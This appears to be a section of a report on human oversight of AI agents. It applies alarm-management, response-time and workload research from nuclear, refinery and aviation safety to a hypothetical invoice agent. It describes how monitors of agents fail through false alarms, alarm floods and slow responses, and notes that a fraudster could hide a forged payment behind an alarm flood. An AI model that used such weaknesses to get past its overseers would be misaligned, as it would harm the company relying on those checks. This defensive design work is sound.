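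Suppose the invoice agent takes 10,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is:

9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8%

The detector classifies 99% of all actions correctly, but the employee who checks its alarms finds nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% and the detector still caught 90% of harmful actions, there would be 9 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about 47% would be real. A safer agent lowers the share of alarms that are real. If it took only one harmful action a week and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

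These figures leave out nuisance alarms. An alarm about a new account number that the employee verified yesterday is correct but unnecessary, and it takes up time just as a false one does.

Most detectors score each action and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. The table shows the trade-off for this detector, using the textbook assumption that the scores of harmful and harmless actions form two bell curves of equal width.

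| Share of harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1 | 82% |

Raising the threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of harmless actions also triples the number of harmful actions it misses. To get only 10 false alarms and still catch nine harmful actions, the developer needs a better detector, perhaps one that can compare the phone number in the email with the one in the signed contract.

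Going the other way, from 1% to 10%, catches roughly one more harmful action a week and adds 900 false alarms. At three minutes each, the extra checks take 45 hours. If the employee's time costs €40 an hour, that is €1,800 a week, far less than one fraudulent payment of €18,400. This calculation supports lowering the threshold and hiring someone, but it assumes that this person checks the nine-hundredth alarm as carefully as the first.

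### The cry-wolf effect

Engineers treat an alarm system and its operator as two detectors in series. The software compares a reading with its limit, and the operator then decides whether to believe the alarm. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), each detector has its own threshold, and the best threshold for one may not be the best for the pair. If designers set the software to catch every disturbance, false alarms multiply. Operators then lose confidence in the alarms and want more evidence before they act, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

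*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how often people respond to unreliable alarms. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten students matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms that were real. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

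For the invoice agent, matching would mean checking about nine of the 109 alarms. If the employee picked those nine at random, they would find, on average, less than one of the nine harmful actions the detector caught. A real employee can do better by glancing at the invoice first, whereas the students had little information besides the alarm.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* and found that people performed better with more reliable diagnostic aids. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with an aid than without one.

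I would be careful about turning that figure into a requirement, because a vendor and an overseer could quote very different reliability figures for the same software and both be correct. Reliability in such studies broadly means how often the aid is right, and the invoice detector is right 99% of the time because nearly everything it checks is harmless. If reliability means the share of alarms that are real, as it did for the students, the same detector scores 8%.

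The evidence from working environments is less worrying. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response, but the researchers found no sign that controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding to them more slowly. Controllers had often begun to turn an aircraft before the alert sounded.

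That last detail probably explains much of the difference. A controller watches the traffic continuously and can tell almost at once whether an alert makes sense. Reactor operators also check other instruments when an alarm reports something improbable. An employee who has other work and looks at the agent only when an alarm arrives is closer to the students' position. Showing the evidence beside the alarm should help, since a false alarm that takes ten seconds to rule out does less damage than one that takes three minutes.

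### Three Mile Island

False alarms wear down attention over weeks, but an alarm flood can overwhelm it within minutes even if every alarm is true.

On 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators believed it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

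The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators on duty, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

Burns and Roe, the firm that engineered the plant, had seen the danger of too many alarms during design, but the President's Commission noted that nobody resolved it. A shift supervisor told the Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so operators were used to working with alarms lit even on ordinary days.

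A second inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, criticised the layout of the alarms. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, the inquiry found that the alarms were located almost at random, and that some important ones were outside the operators' direct view and sounded the same as minor ones. A single button silenced every alarm and stopped all the flashing. NUREG-0700 now recommends separate controls for these two functions.

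### Milford Haven

The alarm flood at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven, in Wales, lasted much longer. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units and started a fire. Operators kept part of the refinery running, unaware that a valve shown as open on the control system was shut. Liquid built up and overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe then broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

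*Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from the British safety regulator HSE, describes a barrage of alarms that lasted for the five hours before an explosion at a refinery. HSE's investigators found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most of the refinery's alarms were high priority, so the priorities did little to help the operators choose which to read.

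The operators at Three Mile Island could not simply stop, because a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. The investigators at Milford Haven thought the unit should have been shut down hours earlier. A company running AI agents will usually be closer to the Milford Haven case, because it can hold most payments for an hour with little harm.

### Ten alarms in ten minutes

HSE then wanted to know how common such problems were. Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed alarm management in chemical and power plants for HSE, and present the survey in *Alarming performance* (1998). According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, HSE's research report concluded that Texaco's problems were widespread in industry and preventable.

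This work contributed to EEMUA 191, a 1999 guide from a British association of industrial plant users. The guide gives figures for how many alarms one operator can handle. ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, and IEC 62682, an international standard from 2014, adopted similar figures.

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, on average | Fewer than one alarm per ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable | About one per ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage |
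| After a major upset | Fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes should be manageable, and more than 100 is excessive | More than 10 in ten minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time |

Three Mile Island and Milford Haven both fall in the worst class for an upset. The industry has found the target of 10 alarms hard to meet. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm*, citing HSE, reports that the control system on one offshore platform had more than 10,000 individual alarms. It adds that during a flood, operators in effect abandon the alarm system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them. People who answer many approval prompts can fall into a similar habit.

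Experienced engineers set the limits mainly by judgement, and experiments came later. *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, in Automation World, describes one experiment in which students' performance fell when the rate reached 20 alarms per ten minutes. They did about 40% better when the display grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them in order of arrival. Operators preferred order of arrival at low rates, so two manufacturers considered displays that would switch to grouping by priority as the rate rose.

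Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* adds that the researchers saw no effect below 10 alarms per ten minutes, so they tested working refinery operators and pipeline controllers at rates of 15 to 30, in one-hour sessions. Of these alarms, 5% were high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, the mix that EEMUA and ISA suggest. The limit of 10 therefore looks cautious for a laboratory task, but that caution is reasonable if a real alarm may take several minutes of work.

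Nuclear research gives a much higher figure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (Brown, O'Hara and Higgins, 2000) cites a 1994 study by Hollywell and Marshall in which operators preferred no more than 15 alarm messages a minute and missed more of them above that rate. Fifteen a minute is 150 per ten minutes, fifteen times the threshold for a flood. However, the study was about messages on a screen, and reading a message takes far less time than deciding how to respond to it.

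The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided against setting an absolute limit on the number of alarms, because how much a person can take in depends on how fast the alarms arrive, whether they form a familiar pattern, whether the person expected them, and how hard the rest of the work is. Its guideline is that designers should cut the number of alarm messages from the unprocessed level and test the result with operators in simulations that set off many alarms at once.

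The industrial limits also don't depend on whether the alarms are true. Spread over a 40-hour week, the invoice detector's 109 alarms average one every 22 minutes, well within the limit for normal operation, although 92% of them are false. An oversight interface would need both a limit on the alarm rate and a minimum share of alarms that are true.

### What happened when researchers removed alarms

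For two decades, researchers used simulators to test whether showing fewer alarms would remedy alarm floods, and the results were less impressive than one would expect.

In a set of 1985 studies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed, Baker and colleagues gave seven crews of two operators an alarm system that removed about half the alarms. The crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, when many alarms were already on. The filtering made little difference to this. In some conditions they had also changed the display, so nobody could separate its effect from that of the filtering.

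Other studies found benefits in narrower circumstances. Fujita (1988, 1989) tested nine crews of three on a Japanese system that lowered the priority of less important alarms. The crews were no quicker to identify the first fault, but they found a second one sooner in three of four scenarios. Fujita concluded that the system made operators less fixated on the first problem. Fink and colleagues (1992) suppressed the alarms that normally accompany a reactor or turbine trip. Operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a typical panel of tiles. One operator objected because the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

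The NRC then sponsored a larger experiment, which staff from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York ran with the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Six crews came from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. They worked in a full simulator with detailed process displays. The researchers varied three features of the alarm system:

- The display showed alarms as tiles in fixed positions, as a few important tiles with message lists, or as part of the diagrams of the plant, again with lists.
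- Processing removed no alarms, about 50% (nuisance alarms, in the NRC's sense of alarms with no operational importance) or about 75% (nuisance alarms and those that only repeated what another alarm had shown).
- Removed alarms either went to a separate low-priority list that stayed in view, or were suppressed until an operator asked for them.

The researchers tested only eight combinations because testing every one would have cost too much. Each crew used each combination twice, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one, for 96 trials in all. Experts compared the crews' actions with an ideal response, and the simulator recorded how far the plant deviated from its best course. The researchers also blanked the screens three times in each scenario and asked the operators what the plant was doing.

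Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively with every alarm system, and removing three quarters of the alarms did not measurably improve the crews' performance overall. The alarm designs had no significant effect on plant performance, even at a lenient statistical threshold (*p* < 0.1). How alarms were displayed and processed had modest effects on the operators' task performance, and these effects varied with the complexity of the scenario.

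All 12 operators nevertheless ranked the system without any processing last, and 10 ranked the one with the greatest reduction first. Ten preferred suppression to the low-priority list because they feared the list might distract them or that they might read it by mistake. Eight liked the mixture of a few tiles and message lists best. When alarms came fast, the operators gave up on the lists and used the tiles, and most stopped scrolling to off-screen alarms.

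The researchers considered whether a flaw in the experiment had hidden differences between the alarm designs and concluded that it had not. All the designs were good and used colour coding, with no deliberately bad version for comparison, and the simulator's other displays gave skilled operators plenty of other ways to see what was wrong. Their explanation seems plausible to me, but six crews are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The experiment also never tested operators with only the alarms to go by.

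An overseer of AI agents may be in the same condition. The employee in the finance department has no diagram of the agent's work and little practice in reading its logs, so a poor alarm display could do more harm than it did at Halden. A company could plant a second, unrelated problem late in a practice run and record whether the employee finds it. The studies suggest that this is a better measure than the number of alarms removed.

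### Alarms from many agents

Companies will want one person to oversee several agents. The limits for control rooms give a rough ceiling on how many alarms that person can handle. A 40-hour week has 240 ten-minute periods, so one person could receive 240 alarms a week at the acceptable rate of one per period, or 480 at the highest manageable rate of two. If each agent takes 10,000 actions a week, 10 of them harmful, and the detector catches nine of those, each agent produces nine true alarms a week, plus any false alarms.

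| False-alarm rate | Alarms per agent each week | Agents per person at the acceptable rate | Agents per person at the highest manageable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 12 | 25 |
| None | 9 | 26 | 53 |

Even with no false alarms, one person could not oversee a hundred such agents, because they would trigger 900 true alarms a week. At that scale the company has to make harmful actions rarer, or let ordinary software block them without waiting for a person. The table also relies on two optimistic assumptions, that the overseer does nothing else and that no alarms arrive at night.

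It also treats the alarms as evenly spread. If they arrived independently, at an average of one every ten minutes, about one ten-minute period in 100 million would contain more than 10. Floods therefore come mostly from shared causes. When the bank's connection fails, 40 agents may each report a failed login within a minute. A faulty update to a model that all the agents use could also set off many alarms at once, and so could a fraudster who writes to every supplier's customers on one morning.

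A collector message, such as "Bank not responding: 40 agents stopped", can replace 40 alarms that have one cause. The processing at Halden that removed 75% of the alarms worked partly this way, by showing causes and suppressing their consequences. The employee should still be able to open the list of 40, because one agent may have lost its login for another reason, such as an intruder changing the password. Fink's operators missed unusual alarms of this kind less often once the routine ones were out of the way.

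Some alarms should go to someone other than the overseer. EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), a set of requirements from the American electricity industry's research institute, calls for sending the details of an equipment fault to maintenance staff and telling the operator only how the fault affects plant operation. For an expired login, the IT department would get the error code and the employee would learn which payments are late. For a similar reason, the Halden operators liked having separate alarms for the reactor and turbine sides, though they sometimes needed to see their colleague's. Two overseers who divide the suppliers between them would also need to see each other's alarms, or neither might notice that suppliers on both lists had changed banks.

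If one person receives more than the flood limit of 10 alarms in ten minutes, the company's software could also hold all irreversible actions by the agents concerned until that person has caught up. A fraudster could then no longer hide one forged invoice behind fifty unusual ones, since none of them would be paid in the meantime. But anyone who can set off 11 alarms could stop the company's payments, so the company would have to exempt wages and other urgent payments in advance and have a second person check them.

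## Workload and the time a person needs to respond

An alarm about the packaging supplier's new account number is useful only if the employee can block the payment before the bank sends it. The employee has to notice the alarm, decide what to do and use the right control, and then the control has to take effect. The response is in time if:

noticing + deciding + acting + taking effect < time before harm

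Suppose the agent changes the account number at 15:10 and the payment leaves at 16:00, so the employee has 50 minutes.

| Step | Minutes, employee at the desk | Minutes, employee in a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 2 | 35 |
| Phone the supplier and decide | 18 | 18 |
| Press the control | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the bank to block the payment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 58 |

The employee at the desk has 25 minutes to spare. The one in the meeting is eight minutes too late, and an instant stop control would save only five minutes. Holding the payment before phoning the supplier helps much more. The decision to hold it might take a minute, and the totals would fall to 8 minutes at the desk and 41 in the meeting.

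### Four seconds in a cruising aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers have to make the same calculation for autopilot failures. In the tests that the FAA circular describes, the crew introduces the failure in the most critical conditions of weight, speed and altitude, and the pilot then waits a set time before starting to recover.

| Stage | Time to assume |
|---|---|
| Recognising a sudden failure | Normally at least 1 second |
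| Reacting in climb, cruise, descent or holding | 3 seconds |
| Reacting on approach or while manoeuvring | 1 second |
| Reacting just before touchdown, for example below 80 feet | No delay |

In cruise, the aircraft therefore flies with the fault for at least four seconds before anyone corrects it. The pilot must then be able to return it to normal flight without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force. The FAA allows a shorter delay near the ground because it expects pilots to watch the instruments closely there.

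These delays apply only if the pilot can notice the failure. For failures that make an autopilot drift slowly off course, the manufacturer has to agree with the FAA on what would reveal the problem. In cruise, an altitude alert can reveal a vertical drift, but a sideways drift may go unnoticed for a long time unless the aircraft has an alert for excessive bank. An agent that pays one supplier twice resembles the sudden failure, while one that overpays every invoice by 1% resembles the slow drift. If nobody noticed the overpayments until the end of the quarter, the reaction time the company had assumed wouldn't matter.

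Little evidence supports the three-second delay. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, quote a 1983 review that found no studies supporting either the three-second or the one-second delay. They add that the figures may have come from tests of airline pilots at a US Air Force base in the 1960s.

Beringer and Harris then measured response times for 29 private and other non-airline pilots in a simulator of a small aircraft. They told the pilots that the study was about the routine use of autopilots. In one failure, the autopilot rolled the aircraft at six degrees a second. The pilots took between 1.8 and 107.1 seconds to disconnect it. Half did so within 8 seconds and 69% within 13. The simulator did not move, so the pilots could not feel the roll, and some may have started correcting by hand before they disconnected. Even so, the range is very wide for a failure that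 many of them rated as easy to diagnose. A pilot may also notice a fault quickly but take longer to decide whether to disconnect, because some organisations prefer pilots to keep working with a mildly faulty autopilot at first, and an owner may want to observe the fault for the repair technician.

Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, review simulator studies from the early 1980s on airliner alerts that need immediate action. Pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to detect an alert, 5 to 6 to decide what to do, and 1 to 2 to start responding, or 8 to 11 seconds in all.

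Pilots respond faster when they know what may be coming and more slowly when they are surprised. In an early study of collision-avoidance systems, pilots took one to seven seconds to respond to an instruction to climb or descend. With a later prototype, which warned them of the other aircraft 40 seconds beforehand, they responded in less than two seconds on average. In another experiment that Cardosi and colleagues describe, an automatic function levelled the aircraft during a descent to keep it from going too fast. Only 7 of 16 pilots understood what had happened and corrected it, after 18 seconds on average. When the display pointed out the conflict between the pilots' settings and the automation, they all responded correctly and sooner.

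Cardosi and colleagues advise treating response times measured in a simulator as a best case, because fatigue, workload and training all affect pilots in service. They also warn that test pilots' behavior does not predict that of ordinary pilots. In an A320 simulator with unreliable airspeed readings, test pilots reacted after 23 seconds on average and airline pilots after 43. Timing the developers who built the invoice agent's alarm, rather than the people who will respond to it, would be the same mistake.

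### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their pilots responded differently from what Boeing had assumed. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high and the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise the nose in these conditions. The system relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

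According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counteract it by pulling on the control column, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim to relieve the force and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the electric trim. On this basis Boeing rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the safety requirements were.

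Boeing checked the assumptions by having pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement, so the pilots saw none of the other alerts that the failure sets off.

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 did get those alerts on 29 October 2018. As the aircraft left the runway at Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the displays on the two sides showed different airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It later did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement with the trim switches but did not fully cancel the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.

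The captain began pulling on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, but he did not use the trim switches until the ten-second movement was over. His first pull came as quickly as Boeing had assumed it would, but the crew never worked out that the stabiliser was running away, so they never used the procedure for it.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. Even with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and switch off the electric trim.

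According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot in the company's own simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS and found the outcome "catastrophic". The committee contrasts this with the four seconds in federal guidance. Boeing was not required to share the finding with the FAA or its customers, and the committee argued that it should have been.

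After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add details of the fault to the flight manual's existing procedure. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that, according to committee chair Peter DeFazio, the agency's analysis projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the Max's service life if nobody corrected the problem. DeFazio said the analysis also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the order and react within ten seconds, despite all the alarms.

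Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. After the automated system MCAS had trimmed the nose down twice, the crew identified the electric trim switches and apparently turned the trim off. This was the right control, but it only stopped further movement. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS acted once more.

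In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA set new requirements for Boeing and all other airliner manufacturers. When manufacturers assume that pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, they should have to consider every alert the failure could produce, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and include them in its rules. Its last two recommendations were to set design standards for displays that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first, and then to require manufacturers to install such displays.

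The same test would suit the invoice agent. If criminals take over the company's mailbox, the agent might change four suppliers' account numbers, lose its bank login and set off an alarm about unusual activity, all within five minutes. A company that has timed its employee's response to one changed account number knows very little about how the employee would handle all these events together.

### Time required and time available

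Nuclear engineers check whether an operator can respond in time by comparing the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the start of an event until an action would come too late, and the time required covers everything from detecting the event to completing the action. The main references are ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard, and NUREG-1852, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on manual actions during fires. The 1984 and 1994 editions of the standard set minimum times that designers had to allow for diagnosis and action before they could rely on an operator.

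NUREG-1852 calls an action feasible if the time required fits within the time available. To count as reliable, the action also needs extra time, because some crews are slower than the one in the demonstration and a drill cannot fully reproduce smoke, noise or stress. Engineers can express this extra time as a percentage:

margin = (time available − time required) / time required

The employee at the desk, who needs 25 of the 50 minutes, has a margin of 100%, while the one in the meeting has a margin of about -14%. If both hold the payment before phoning the supplier, their margins rise to 525% and 22%. A meeting that overran by ten minutes would use up the 22% margin.

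Neither document gives the time a company's employees take to phone suppliers. But an inspector using the method could ask when timing starts and stops, how the company measured the time required, and why the margin is large enough. The European draft's clause on reaction timeframes could require the same information.

### Measuring workload

The time required also depends on what else the person is doing. Workload is the demand of a task relative to the capacity of the person doing it, so the same forty invoices can be easy for an experienced employee and overwhelming for a new one. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* describes how nuclear plant designers divide a plant's functions into tasks, combine the tasks into jobs and assign the jobs to staff positions. The designers then check that each position's workload is acceptable.

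The best-known measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six aspects of it from 0 to 100. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of aspects and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose an aspect becomes its weight. An employee might rate a busy afternoon at the end of the month like this:

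| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Performance (higher means worse) | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |

The products add up to 1,000, and dividing by 15 gives a score of about 67. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which would be 52.5 here, so a company comparing two interfaces has to use the same scoring method for both.

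The questionnaire is easy to administer, but people fill it in afterwards and may misremember. It also has no agreed score above which work becomes unsafe, so it is better for comparing how demanding different designs are than for setting a limit.

Researchers can also measure workload by giving people a second task during their main work, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves less spare capacity. The employee could respond to a small light beside the screen during a practice run, but the extra task adds to the workload it measures, so it shouldn't be used in real payment runs. Researchers also use physical signs, such as how often people blink and how long their eyes rest on one place, but these are harder to interpret.

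### Too much to do and too little

People under too much pressure tend to narrow their attention and drop tasks. On the Lion Air accident flight, the captain was holding the aircraft up by trimming against MCAS while the first officer searched for a checklist. Neither was properly watching the flight path. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived. Nobody knows why the captain left this out, but workload is one plausible reason.

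An overseer of agents may have too little to do for most of the day. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. His volunteers watched a clock-like dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step each second, and 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps. The volunteers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and most of it appeared within the first hour.

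About one movement in 150 was a double jump. If one in a thousand of the invoice agent's actions is harmful, the employee is looking for something much rarer. It is also much harder to spot, because a fraudulent account number looks like any other.

Researchers disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they monitor for rare events. One explanation is underload, in which people's attention drops because a task is too easy. Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002, based on driving-simulator experiments, that people's capacity for attention shrinks to match the demands of an easy task. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for rare events is hard and stressful, citing high scores on the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. Part of the decline may also occur because people are less willing to report a doubtful signal once they learn how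 rare real ones are.

If underload is the explanation, giving the employee more to do may help, whereas fatigue would call for shorter watches and more breaks. Mary Cummings and colleagues found in 2013 that people may manage part of the problem themselves. Their volunteers supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, and one did well by switching regularly between the vehicles and other activities.

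This supports giving the employee in the finance department short checks at fixed times and a loud alarm, rather than a job that requires constant watching. The evidence is weaker for an agent that can do serious damage between two checks, because the volunteers' vehicles mostly worked adequately without their help.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Companies may try to cure underload by giving each overseer more agents. Robotics researchers estimate the limit, which they call fan-out, with a simple formula:

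FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to deal with it. If NT is 12 minutes and IT is 3 minutes, the person can deal with four other agents while the first works alone, so the fan-out is 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents.

The formula leaves out waiting. An overseer who returns to an agent has to work out what it has done, and an agent that needs help may have to wait for the overseer to finish with another. If this adds 3 minutes to each interaction, the fan-out falls to 12 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 3. Adding the delay to interaction time is reasonable when the overseer spends it reading the log, but it underestimates the fan-out when the agent is in a queue and the overseer is working on something else.

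In simulations of drone supervision, Cummings and Paul Mitchell found in 2008 that counting the time drones spent waiting for a person reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from supervisors not noticing that a drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones that people managed only by exception, the reduction was 36%. Companies that advertise how many agents one employee can run should therefore be asked how their figure accounts for the time before anyone notices that an agent needs attention.

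The formula also assumes that agents need attention at regular intervals and never two at once. If both times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model predicts that each of five agents will wait about 3.7 minutes on average whenever it needs help, even though the overseer is idle for a fifth of the day. With three agents, the average wait is about 1.4 minutes. Whether these waits are acceptable depends on what an agent can do in the meantime.

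Neglect time is the hardest part to measure for AI agents. The time until the agent asks for help is the wrong measure, because an invoice agent with a forged account number may never ask. At 12 tool calls a minute, an agent takes 144 actions in 12 minutes. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 13%. To keep that chance at 1%, the overseer would have to return after ten actions, or 50 seconds. If each check takes three minutes, the fan-out is 1.3, so one person could supervise only one agent. Alarm rates impose a separate limit, and the lower of the two applies.

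### When the agent is faster than the person

If an overseer needs 25 minutes to respond, an agent that pays three invoices a minute will have paid about 75 of them before the overseer can stop it. If the average invoice is €2,000, that is €150,000. More training might reduce the response time to 15 minutes, but the company would still lose €90,000. The remaining options are to slow down the harmful part of the agent's work, limit how much of it the agent can do, or make it easier to undo.

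The first option is delayed execution. The agent can prepare payments at full speed while the bank holds each one for an hour. The hold should last as long as the employee needs to respond, plus a margin, and it has to start when the employee could first see the problem. If the alarm comes 40 minutes into a one-hour hold, the employee has only 20 minutes left. The company also has to decide what happens when nobody responds. Releasing the payment gets suppliers paid on time but treats an absent employee's silence as consent, while keeping the hold could leave wages unpaid.

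Limits set in advance work even when nobody is watching. The FAA circular gives an example for autopilots that can cause a deviation near the ground. Manufacturers measure how much height the aircraft loses before the pilot recovers from the worst failure they have identified. For one type of approach, the pilot may then use the autopilot only down to 50 feet or twice that height loss, whichever is greater. If the aircraft loses 60 feet, the limit is 120 feet. This keeps the autopilot off at heights where the pilot may not have time to recover.

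For payments, the corresponding limit is a spending rate:

highest safe rate = acceptable loss / time required

If the company can accept a loss of €20,000 and the employee needs 25 minutes to respond, the agent may spend €800 a minute, or one average invoice every two and a half minutes. Paying the 40 invoices would take 100 minutes instead of 13, a delay few suppliers would notice. The €18,400 payment to the packaging supplier equals 23 minutes of spending at that rate, so the company might reasonably send it for separate approval.

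Reversibility extends the time before harm becomes permanent. The accounts system can keep old versions of every record, and a file store can keep deleted files for 30 days. These copies have to be kept for longer than it takes to discover a problem, which may be months for a slow error. If the company checks prices once a quarter, a 30-day archive won't contain the supplier records from before the overpayments began.

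An email that someone has read has no such period. The recruitment agent could instead send 20 of its 280 rejections, wait until a recruiter has checked a few of them, and then send the rest. If the recruiter found a mistake in the ranking, it would have reached at most 20 applicants, and the recruiter would not have had to react quickly.

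## Automation bias and complacency

A recruiter with plenty of time may still approve a bad ranking because the agent has usually been right. Psychologists distinguish complacency from automation bias. Complacency is monitoring usually reliable automation too little, as when the recruiter stops opening the applications. Automation bias is accepting the automation's output without checking it, as when the recruiter sees a strong applicant near the bottom and assumes the agent had a good reason.

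### When trust is justified

Nobody checks everything, and an employee who skips some checks may be using their time well. Suppose checking an invoice takes three minutes, which costs the company €2 at €40 an hour, and always reveals an error if there is one. The check is worth making if:

probability of an error × loss from the error > cost of the check

The probability has to exceed 1 in 100 for a €200 invoice, but only 1 in 9,200 for the packaging supplier's €18,400 invoice. If the agent gets about one payment in a thousand wrong, the employee can reasonably let the small invoice through, but not the large one.

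A missed error doesn't prove that someone was complacent. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray raised this objection to much of the research and argued that researchers must first work out how much checking would have been right. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because training and new procedures do not address all the causes of such errors. An employee who misses a forged account number may trust the agent too much, or may not know which screen shows the old number.

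Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system when it is wrong. Suppose an agent changes the account number on a payment because of a forged note. The employee reviewing the payment makes an error of omission if they overlook the change because the agent did not mention it. They make an error of commission if the agent says the note is genuine and they approve the payment even though the signed contract shows a different number.

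### The classic experiments

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the automation failed to correct a malfunction, the volunteers had to notice and correct it themselves. For some volunteers, the automation corrected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, the share switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

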